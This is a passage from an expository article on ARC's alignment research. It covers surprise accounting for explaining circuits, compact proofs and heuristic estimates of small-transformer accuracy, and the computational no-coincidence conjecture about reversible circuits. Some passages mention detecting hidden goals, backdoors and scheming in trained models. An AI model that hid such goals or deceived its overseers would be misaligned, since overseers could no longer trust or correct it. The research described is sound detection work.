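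Hilton adds that a better explanation could exist if his construction was accidentally redundant, which it is. The circuit outputs TRUE as long as its two halves are never both FALSE, even if they aren't exact opposites. For example, "a OR b" and "NOT a OR NOT b" are never both FALSE, even though both gates are ORs. Each pair of gates has four possible combinations, and only one of them can cause a failure (two ANDs or two ORs, depending on the NOT gates further along). Checking that none of the seven pairs has the bad combination takes 7 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.9 bits instead of 7, which lowers the total to about 18.9. A match between surprise and optimization is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that little is missing.

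The test also helps decide when a lookup table, which lists inputs with their outputs, is a good enough explanation. For Hilton's circuit, a table would take 256 bits, far more than 23. If someone had instead chosen the 256 outputs by flipping a coin and then built a circuit to produce them, a table would still take 256 bits, but there would be no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

Hilton applies the same standard to a neural network that has memorized facts. The table is acceptable unless an explanation based on how the network generalizes has a lower total surprise. A table is plausibly acceptable for a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama", because nothing inside the network explains why those two words go together. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that the model continues the name this way because of events in the world.

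### Similar methods in statistics

Statisticians have long balanced the complexity of a model against how well it fits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives a model with k adjustable parameters, fitted to n data points, the score

k ln n − 2 ln L

where L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The first term penalizes complexity and the second penalizes poor fit. Hilton considers total surprise very similar, since it also adds the cost of an explanation to what the explanation leaves unaccounted for.

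Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and of the data given the model. In the LessWrong discussion of ARC's post, Hilton wrote that this principle and surprise accounting share a basic idea but solve different problems. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and compares explanations of it. If minimum description length were applied to a dataset of the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, the result would be a much simpler circuit, such as "x₁ OR NOT x₁". That circuit fits the data perfectly but doesn't help to explain why the original circuit always outputs TRUE.

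In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the behavior, minus the explanation's length. They thought this exact form was unreasonable because length is a poor measure of how surprising an explanation is. Hilton's version replaces length with surprise, but this requires deciding how likely each fact was before anyone looked at the circuit.

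### The choice of a reference class

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit. Hilton answered that he had compared the circuit with an imagined population, or reference class, of random circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each connection into a gate has a 50% chance of having a NOT gate. He called this choice of reference class somewhat arbitrary.

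Choosing a different class of circuits changes the scores, even though the circuit stays the same. Suppose each gate is equally likely to be an AND, an OR or an XOR, which outputs TRUE when its inputs differ. The circuit contains no XOR gates, but noticing that its final gate is an OR now takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A pair of gates consists of one AND and one OR with probability 2/9, so noticing this takes about 2.17 bits for each of the seven pairs instead of 1.

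| Facts in the explanation | Total if gates are AND or OR | Total if gates are AND, OR or XOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 107.25 | 107.83 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 107.17 | 122.20 |
| Final OR gate, NOT pattern and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 31.77 |

The ranking of the explanations changes too. In the second class, the NOT pattern alone makes the score about 14 bits worse. Random gates that may be XORs weaken the correlation much faster, from −1 to about −0.005 by the final gate, so the pattern uses 15 bits and saves less than 1.

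One can also choose a class that makes the explanation very short. If half of all circuits in the class came from Hilton's recipe, it would take only 1 bit to say that this circuit was one of them. The reader also pointed out that an explanation has to identify the gate it describes. Picking out one gate among 15 would add log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, which Hilton did not count.

The accuracy conditions for estimators had the same weakness because they depended on a choice of population. Hilton said the arbitrary choice of reference class was an obstacle to formalizing both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. ARC wanted to allow explanations that use other classes, combine several, or rely on subjective classes that don't correspond to precise probabilities. He said a paper in preparation would explore these questions without resolving the core issue, and that much of the accounting was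 still ambiguous or informal.

This matters little for Hilton's circuit, because the full explanation scores much better in both columns of the table. It would matter more for a network if two explanations had similar scores and only one included a hidden goal.

### Surprise as a training objective

Hilton found the patterns in his circuit easily because he had put them there. For neural networks, ARC hoped in 2024 that a program could find explanations by minimizing total surprise. Hilton outlined three steps:

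1. Write a generic explanation with adjustable parameters. In the circuit, these would be the labels "same" and "different" on each pair of connections. In a network, they could be the parameters of a statistical model of the network's internal values.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce total surprise, using gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains networks. ARC expected to do this while the network itself was being trained, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the network, including any backdoors.
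3. Use the finished explanation to check whether the network has the desired properties.

A reader objected that the circuit example starts from a claim already known to be true, whereas nobody knows in advance that a model will never do something dangerous. Hilton suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support, for example that the model misbehaves less than once in a million runs. One would then look for the best explanation of that claim and use it to calculate how likely misbehavior is.

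For example, suppose someone has tested only some of the circuit's inputs and has seen TRUE each time. The OR explanation's total is 1 bit plus 0.415 bits for each tested input, while the full explanation's total is always 23 bits. After 54 tests, the full explanation has the lower total, and it implies that the other 202 inputs also give TRUE.

Rare behavior is harder to explain, because a fact that affects very few outputs may take more bits to state than it saves. Hilton proposed first finding the best explanation of the model's overall performance and then "fine-tuning" it to concentrate on the rare outputs. He said ARC was considering objectives other than surprise for events too rare to sample.

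Applying the score to networks also requires a new way to count bits. Suppose an explanation lists which pairs of internal values are correlated and treats all others as independent. Later proposals include three measures of its cost:

- Description length counts the bits needed to write the explanation down, for example 1 bit for each listed pair.
- Information gain measures how much more probable the network's actual internal values become once the explanation includes the correlations. For two normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.9, the average gain is about 1.2 bits.
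- Computational cost measures the extra work of calculating an estimate with the explanation.

Description length and information gain agree on Hilton's circuit, but attempts to find a general relation between them have failed. The score also adds up how poorly the explanation fits each output. The circuit has exactly 256 outputs, but a network with continuous inputs has no natural number of them, so it is unclear how many to include. Including more gives a poor fit more weight relative to the bits counted for the explanation itself.

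The estimator can also contain information that should count toward the explanation's length. For example, an estimator with a built-in option to run the circuit on every input would need only a 1-bit explanation to turn that option on. Counting computation would reveal this, but computation and surprise are measured in different units.

### Objections to a single score

In a comment under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Vaintrob praised the post on surprise accounting but thought it skipped the main difficulty. In his view, it shows how to measure an explanation of a system someone already knows how to interpret, but not how heuristic arguments would produce that understanding. He also worried more broadly that ARC had built a large research plan on this unproven foundation. Hilton said the comment was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and that his reply didn't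 fully rebut its central concern.

Even in the circuit, the score gives little guidance in searching for an explanation. Noticing the AND/OR pattern before the NOT pattern would have raised the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits, because unexplained NOT gates would still hide the relation between the halves. Noticing the NOT pattern first lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A program that kept only changes that lowered the total could easily miss the complete explanation.

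A score can also reward the wrong discoveries. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written by a former ARC researcher in 2025, describes a hypothetical model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting these facts. By most measures, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better. A search might therefore use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before reaching the parts of the model where deception could be.

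One defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from others, without anyone specifying the trade-offs. A well-designed score for explanations could lead to the same choices. If the model derives its deceptive behavior from other beliefs and aims, the explanation would then have to derive that behavior too, rather than treat good behavior as a basic fact. The author was unconvinced, because ordinary training doesn't necessarily rule out scheming.

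By 2026, ARC had changed this part of the plan. A researcher who had rejoined ARC wrote in the same discussion that the organization no longer seemed to need a score for deciding what to explain. Instead, the explanation would be about as large as the network and would cover all the structure that training had produced. The estimator would handle unimportant details by using more computation on them.

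The researcher still wanted explanations to rest on the simplest possible facts about the training data. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact. An explanation shouldn't assume that a particular model always behaves nicely when asked, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC had not yet tested whether it could separate the two kinds of fact in practice.

### Surprise accounting in 2026

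ARC still uses surprise accounting, mainly as a standard for complete understanding. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that ARC published in January 2026, applies Hilton's test to training. It defines full understanding of a network as having an estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

The smallest worked example is a ten-parameter network whose task is to indicate which of two numbers is smaller. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane contains the input. The network always answers correctly in any region where the coefficients are equal. In some regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show this.

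ARC counted the surprise of its explanation as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four of the regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients in the other two regions are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹ | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

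Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the explanation predicts the network's error rate very closely. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions almost equal. On this basis, ARC is fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully. But the comparison is less certain than for Hilton's circuit, because nobody has a recipe from which to count the bits of optimization. The number of bits in the network's weights gives only a loose upper limit, which is 320 if each weight takes up 32 bits.

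The limit is more useful for showing that an explanation is inadequate. The explanation of the ten-parameter network checks one region at a time, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In deeper networks, the surprise of such an explanation would far exceed the number of bits in the weights, so ARC would not count it as a full understanding even if its estimate were exact.

For practical purposes, ARC now usually compares an estimate's error with the error of sampling using the same amount of compute. This is easier to measure than surprise and more relevant to estimating the probability of rare outputs. ARC also generally considers it an easier goal than full understanding, which it now focuses on less.

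## A small transformer that finds the largest number, explained by proof and by heuristic argument

The best explanation of Hilton's circuit turned out to be a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove guarantees about the accuracy of trained networks by using mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering a network into an algorithm that people can understand. They also wanted to see whether understanding a network better makes the proof shorter. ARC funded the project, and Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic argument about a network of the same design.

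### The network and its task

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has one layer and no MLPs, the blocks of neurons that language models also contain. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. On average, the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

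The network has one attention head, which gives each of the four positions a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then blends information from the four positions in those proportions. The output is a score for every possible answer, and the highest one wins. Gross and colleagues divided this calculation into three parts:

- The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.
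- The copying part raises the answer score of whichever number receives attention. It works reliably for numbers above about 6.
- A direct path leads from the last number to the answer scores without passing through the attention head, and has little effect.

For example, in the sequence 17, 42, 40, 5, the number 42 receives about 12 times (3.44²) as much attention as 40. That gives 42 about 92% of the total attention, so the network mostly copies it. The order of the numbers has little effect.

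### How an account of the parts becomes a guarantee

Each proof has two components. The first is a theorem about a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy, for every network of this design.

The second is a record of running C on one particular network. If C returns 0.95, the network is at least 95% accurate. The record is far longer than the theorem, so the paper measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

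The theorem has to hold even for networks that work in a different way, so C can't rely on the account of the parts being correct. For instance, if the account treats the direct path as unimportant, C has to calculate from the weights how large the path's effect could be, and then assume that this effect always favors a wrong answer. This is called a pessimal ablation. A mistaken account can therefore lower the guarantee but can't make it false.

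In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and returns the exact share of correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. For sequences of twenty numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took.

**The cubic proof.** This proof uses the division into parts, and C proceeds in four steps:

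1. It multiplies the weights into five tables, which give the effects of each number and each position on attention, their effects on the answer scores, and the effect of the direct path. After that, evaluating a sequence takes little more than calculating the attention shares.
2. It considers only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 17, 30, 42, 5, these include 17, 17, 42, 5 and 30, 30, 42, 5. The authors prove that if the network is right on all the pure sequences that belong to a sequence, it is right on that sequence too.
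3. It doesn't check every order of a pure sequence, but assumes the position effects that would do the most harm.
4. It counts the sequences whose pure sequences all pass, and divides by 64⁴.

The second step works because attention blends the numbers, so a mixture of 17 and 30 should do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. The simplest worst case puts all the attention on a wrong number, which would give a guarantee of 0%, so the proof also has to establish limits on how much attention the wrong numbers can receive.

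The proof is called "cubic" because there are on the order of 64³ combinations of a largest, a last and one other number. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average. It also works for longer sequences, guaranteeing 88.4% for twenty numbers in under two minutes.

Because C checks the sequences in groups, it can also be used to bound the accuracy for other mixtures of the same inputs, including ones that differ from the test data, which sampling can't do. But a 95.31% guarantee leaves about 787,000 sequences uncovered. The average network gets only about 13,000 of these wrong, but the proof doesn't identify which ones. If a network misbehaved on one sequence, that sequence could be among the 787,000.

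### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

The authors tried 102 proof strategies, and the other 100 are shorter than the cubic proof. These shorter proofs are too short to cover every combination of three numbers, so they bound some parts of the network separately and add up the bounds. This discards information about which effects occur together.

Suppose that when the last number is even, one part of the model adds 10 to the correct answer's score and another part subtracts 10, and that when the last number is odd, neither part changes the score. The two effects always cancel out. But the first part contributes at least 0 and the second at least −10, so a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a total of −10, which never occurs.

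One remedy is to calculate the second part's average for each kind of last number and move that average into the first part before looking for the lowest values. In the example, this gives the correct total of 0. In the trained networks, the change doubles the guarantee of the basic sub-cubic proof. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
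| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging remedy | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with the cheapest treatment of attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three proofs take about equally many operations here, but the cheapest treatment would save more in a larger network.

Worst-case errors also compound when one calculation feeds into another. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each containing one strong pattern, related to the size of the numbers, and a remainder that looks like noise. A proof that uses little compute bounds the four remainders separately, without multiplying them out. In slides from the Topos Institute (2024), the exact value of the resulting error, measured as the largest difference within a row, is about 1.8, while the bound obtained one matrix at a time is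 about 97. Overestimating by a factor of 2.7 at each of the four matrices is enough to produce this gap, because the four factors multiply to about 53. The bound is too loose to guarantee more than trivial accuracy.

The remainders do little harm in practice, but a proof must show why they can't do more. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand.

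A more faithful account of the network also raises the guarantee for a proof of a given length. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tend to be higher for networks whose attention scores follow a single pattern more closely, although the correlation is moderate. But using the account to shorten the proof means ignoring more of the network's details, which usually lowers the guarantee by more than a more faithful account raises it.

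### Approximating the errors instead of bounding them

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, replaced the worst cases with the presumption of independence. His network receives ten different numbers from 1 to 64. He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability that it gives to the correct answer. For each possible largest number, his program goes through the following steps:

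1. It fixes the last number as well, and calculates how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for a randomly chosen other position. Apart from rounding, this step is exact.
2. It converts the scores into attention shares, treating the scores at different positions as independent. It then averages over the possible last numbers.
3. It estimates the distribution of every answer score by treating the contributions of the largest number, the other numbers and the direct path as independent.
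4. It converts the answer scores into the probability of the correct answer.

The final estimate is a weighted average over the possible largest numbers and takes about three seconds to compute. The program represents each distribution by only ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on.

The attention shares add up to 1, so when the largest number receives less attention than usual, the others receive more. Wu's program ignores this relation in the third step, which introduces some error.

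The fairest comparison is with the proofs for ten numbers, although those concern ordinary accuracy and allow repeated numbers.

| Method | Result | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | at least 91.4% | 99.88% |
| Sub-cubic proof | at least 67.4% | 99.88% |
| Wu's estimate, well-trained network | 99.992% | 99.990% |
| Wu's estimate, 100 networks with added noise | about 2.5 percentage points too high on average | varies |

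The match for the well-trained network is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points. The networks with added noise are a better test, because Wu's small random changes to every weight lowered their accuracy by different amounts. He was "somewhat satisfied" with the estimates and argued that they were unlikely to result from cherry-picking, because the method had few adjustable settings and he hadn't used its performance to choose changes. But one of those settings is the number of values per distribution, and increasing it consistently lowers the estimate.

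These estimates are much closer to the truth than the proofs' guarantees. But Wu's program usually overstated a network's accuracy, which is more dangerous than understating it, the only error a proof can make. Wu also suspected that his explanation would fail ARC's surprise accounting test, because it probably contains more bits of surprise than the network's parameters could account for.

### Whether proofs can work for large networks

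ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. In one of its examples, a curve-detecting neuron in an image classifier receives input from an earlier curve detector. Researchers explain the later neuron by this connection. To prove anything about that neuron, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal.

The experiments with the small transformer support ARC's view that worst-case errors make short proofs loose, but they are much weaker evidence that heuristic arguments will do better in large networks. Wu wrote his argument by hand for a one-layer network, and he found it hard to say which part of his program was the estimator G and which was the explanation π. So he hadn't built a general checker that could accept explanations of other networks.

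Gross and colleagues defend proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding. They attribute the difficulties with proofs to difficulties in understanding networks, and they take a loose guarantee as a sign that nobody understands some part of the network well enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on standards for interpretability, likewise treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

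The best evidence for this view comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), in which Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work, and the usual experiments had not settled the matter.

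The verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation π as input. It first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, running this network once is enough to find the margin by which the correct answer always beats the others. The verifier then bounds the difference between the idealized and real networks on each input. Wherever the margin is larger than the difference, the real network must also be right.

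One of the earlier explanations gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in a third of the time that brute force takes, but it also gave 0% for about half of the networks. When they inspected these failures, they learned that their understanding was incomplete, because many of the networks didn't have the structure that the explanation described. But they caution that a poor guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because someone may have translated it badly into a proof.

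Work on modular addition extended the method to MLPs, which the first transformer lacked. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers a and b and output the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

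Here c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The right side, and therefore the integral, is largest when c is the correct answer, a + b. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

Yip and colleagues could bound the error of this approximation without trying every input, because the slope of the curve limits how far the curve can get from the top of each rectangle. For the main network they studied, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Errors from rectangles that are too high partly cancel errors from neighboring ones that are too low, but they knew no efficient way to account for this. Their proof therefore had the weakness that ARC describes, even though they understood the mechanism well. The proof also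 bounds the error of only one step of the calculation, not the network's accuracy.

Later results have covered more components, but only for small networks or narrow claims. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, wrote an algorithm that can prove that a particular text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that nothing added after it, up to a certain length, can change the output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer that included an MLP and other standard components. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention for all small changes to one input, whereas Gross and colleagues sought guarantees over all inputs.

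The most direct attempt to scale compact proofs is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). It addresses the problem that someone has to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers with one shared list of features, and the paper gives a general procedure for turning such a description into a proof. At each layer, the error obeys

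new error ≤ K × previous error + error added at this layer

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 1, the bound reaches 1,023 after ten layers.

When applied to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, this method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the accumulated errors were too large to give one for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description, so there is some room for improvement. The researchers expect other ways of dividing up the calculation to reduce the errors further.

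In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described proof-based methods as limited to small models. None of this shows that these methods can't work on large networks, but it fits ARC's prediction. Researchers have automated part of the work of writing proofs, but errors still compound.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical errors, and Gross's slides, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, list heuristic arguments as a possible solution to the problem of noise. These estimates would not guarantee the network's accuracy, so a mistaken account of the network could make the network look more accurate than it is.

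## Random reversible circuits and the conjecture that unlikely properties have checkable explanations

Researchers explained small networks after working out by hand what each one does. This leaves open whether a large network has a good explanation at all. ARC believes that it does, based on the no-coincidence principle, which is that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers argues for this principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023).

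### Why Gowers expects reasons

Gowers wanted to understand why mathematicians are confident about statements nobody has proved. For example, they believe π is normal, which means that every sequence of digits appears as often as it would in a random string. But nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π after some point is a 0 or a 1.

His own argument is that if the digits were biased, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits. Mathematicians have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding any bias. The remaining question is whether there is some very strange reason, not necessarily a proof, for π not to be normal.

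The support for the principle is mathematical experience. One of Gowers's examples is the number

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

The number is within a trillionth of a whole number because it is the sum of a series that starts with two whole numbers, 640,320³ and 744, and all the remaining terms are extremely small. This reason is not obvious from the way the number is built.

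The same example shows the risk of guessing from patterns, since someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places, all of them 9s, could reasonably have concluded that the number was whole. Gowers also limits his principle to statements that are natural enough, because anyone can construct an artificial statement to fit a coincidence. That limit is awkward for ARC, because a program can't easily judge whether a statement is natural.

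### The computational conjecture

In 2023, ARC settled on a version of the conjecture precise enough to be true or false, which Neyman (2025) published in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. One can therefore run the whole circuit backwards, and each possible output comes from exactly one input.

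A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier V(C, π) that receives a circuit and an explanation and meets three conditions:

1. V runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
2. For every circuit with property P(C), there is an explanation π of polynomial length that V accepts.
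3. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V rejects every possible π.

Neyman suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each. The wires enter the gates of each layer in random order, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates that take three bits and return three.

To see why P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that C shuffled all the 3n-bit strings completely at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also does. If one treats these chances as independent, the probability that it never happens is

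(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros. About a million of them should give an output that also ends in twenty zeros, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−455,000).

Actual circuits have the property much more often than this because some have a structure that produces it. Neyman's example is the circuit that flips every bit, so that final zeros always become ones, but a single wire is enough. Suppose that every gate on one of the last n wires either keeps or flips that wire's bit, whatever the other bits are, and that the number of flips is odd. A 0 on that wire always comes out as a 1, so P(C) is true. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 keep the bit on a given wire and 576 flip it, or one gate in 35 altogether. For n = 20 the wire passes through 400 gates, and a random circuit contains such a wire with probability about 10^(−617).

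That is still tiny, but it is hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude greater than 10^(−455,000). Anyone who finds a circuit with property P(C) should therefore expect a structural reason rather than luck. Here the explanation only has to name the wire, and V can follow it through the 400 gates. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has an explanation V can check.

### Versions that ARC gave up

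ARC first tried the idea on random graphs, which are collections of points with random connections. If a graph has far more triangles than expected by chance, there should be a reason. This turned out to be true, but only because the setting is so simple. In such a graph, some point must belong to far too many triangles, and an explanation can name that point. In the discussion under Neyman's post, ARC adds that Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to the permanent. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough and turned to circuits.

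Giving the same output for every input, as Hilton's circuit does, was the obvious property to try next, but it failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so a constant output is no coincidence. V could also ignore the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Reversible circuits avoid the first problem because they never give the same output for two different inputs. P(C) avoids the second because, in a typical circuit, only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates it, so for large n a few random inputs would almost certainly include no violations.

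### Why V may accept some circuits without the property

The third condition seems oddly lenient, because it lets V accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits even though P(C) is false for nearly all of them. It is this lenient because of a famous open problem.

If P(C) is false, a single input can prove it: one that ends in n zeros and whose output does too, which anyone can check by running the circuit. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates of this kind, such as "Is there such an input?", and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do, such as "Is P(C) true?" Showing that P(C) is true means ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs, and there is no obvious certificate for that.

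Neyman shows that deciding P(C) is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output. Then build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and returns x and y unchanged. It also returns z unchanged if D(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z consists of zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property if and only if D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has this last step the wrong way round.)

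If V had to reject every circuit without the property, an accepted explanation would therefore certify that D never outputs 1. Every claim of this kind would then have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP. Neyman notes that the conjecture with 100% in place of 99% is in fact equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think the two classes differ.

The 99% requirement makes V's task much easier, because V can accept any circuit that doesn't look random. ARC compares this with a long string of random bits, in which the proportion of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, though some strings are exceptions. Similarly, V could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions. V could also easily accept the circuit built from D, without finding out whether D ever outputs 1, because two thirds of the circuit's bits never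 change.

### How this differs from checking a proof

Another of Neyman's examples shows how little an accepted explanation can establish. In it, a reversible circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits without any visible pattern. Those 2n bits have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. On average one of them does, so the chance that none do is about 1/e, or 37%.

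V has to accept every circuit of this type that has the property. If the scrambled part has no structure, nothing distinguishes the 37% that have it from the rest, so the observation that the first n bits don't change should be enough for V to accept any such circuit. Even after V accepted an explanation, there would be a 63% chance that P(C) is false.

| | Proof verifier | V in the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
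| If the claim is true | There may be no short proof | There is always a short explanation |
| If the claim is false | Rejects every supposed proof | May accept an explanation, but for at most 1% of random circuits |
| What acceptance establishes | The claim is true | The circuit is atypical |

The formal guarantee is weak even for random circuits. P(C) holds for far fewer than one in a hundred random circuits, so V could meet all three conditions even if nearly all the random circuits it accepted lacked the property. Neyman also concedes that the explanation π need not describe any structure, since the conjecture requires only some text that V accepts. ARC, however, wants a V that accepts a circuit because π describes a structure that could produce the property. Such a π would be a heuristic argument, and V would define the formal language for writing it. The 2022 work on estimators lacked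 such a language.

Every trained neural network is atypical compared with a random one, so a verifier that showed only that a network is atypical would not help detect a hidden goal.

### Attempts to prove, refute or strengthen it

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and doing either is likely to be very hard. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. He still thinks researchers might find a particular V that very probably works.

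The conjecture would follow from NP = coNP, so disproving it would solve a major open problem by showing that NP and coNP differ. As the computer scientist Glauber De Bona points out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a disproof would also show that P is not equal to NP (here P is the class of problems with fast solutions, not the property of circuits). De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

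One reader of Neyman's post argued that nobody could exhibit a counterexample, because it would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have the property but lack short explanations. Any proof that they all have the property would be finite, so it could serve as the explanation for each of them. Neyman replied that this rules out only explicit counterexamples, and that someone might still show that every V misses some circuit without being able to say which.

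In his informal notes, *refuting NCP*, Alek Westover tries other kinds of objects, including random logical formulas that have no solution. Proofs that such a formula has no solution are usually exponentially long in the systems researchers have studied. But Westover concedes that these attempts don't count, because they start from a property that really is rare, whereas ARC's principle concerns properties that occur much more often than a simple probability estimate predicts. In the circuits above, for example, the estimate was 10^(−455,000), but the true frequency is at least about 10^(−617).

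Several readers thought 99% was an arbitrary choice, and De Bona tried to show that a verifier V that achieves it could be made stricter. A circuit C is a false alarm if V accepts it even though it lacks the property. De Bona constructs a second reversible circuit that has the property exactly when C is not a false alarm. The stricter verifier requires an explanation of both circuits. If C has the property, so does the second circuit, and both explanations exist. If C is a false alarm, the second circuit lacks the property, so the stricter verifier accepts C only if V wrongly accepts the second circuit too.

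This helps only if V doesn't make the second mistake every time, which De Bona has to assume. If each round eliminates half of the remaining false alarms, seven rounds reduce them from 1% to less than 0.01% of circuits. The extra rounds also increase the running time. If the translation squares the size of the circuit, for example, the exponent in the bound on the running time doubles with every round and is 128 times as large after seven.

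An ARC researcher answered that if the resources required grew slowly enough, one could reduce V's mistakes to zero, since the number of circuits is only exponential. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP after all. The researcher thought this was unlikely to have an easy proof.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace the random circuits. They needed networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its incoming signal, is nonlinear and has an average of zero when its input is normally distributed.

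Suppose that the values inside the network for two different inputs have correlation k at one layer. At the next layer, the correlation is

average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂) ÷ average of σ(z)²

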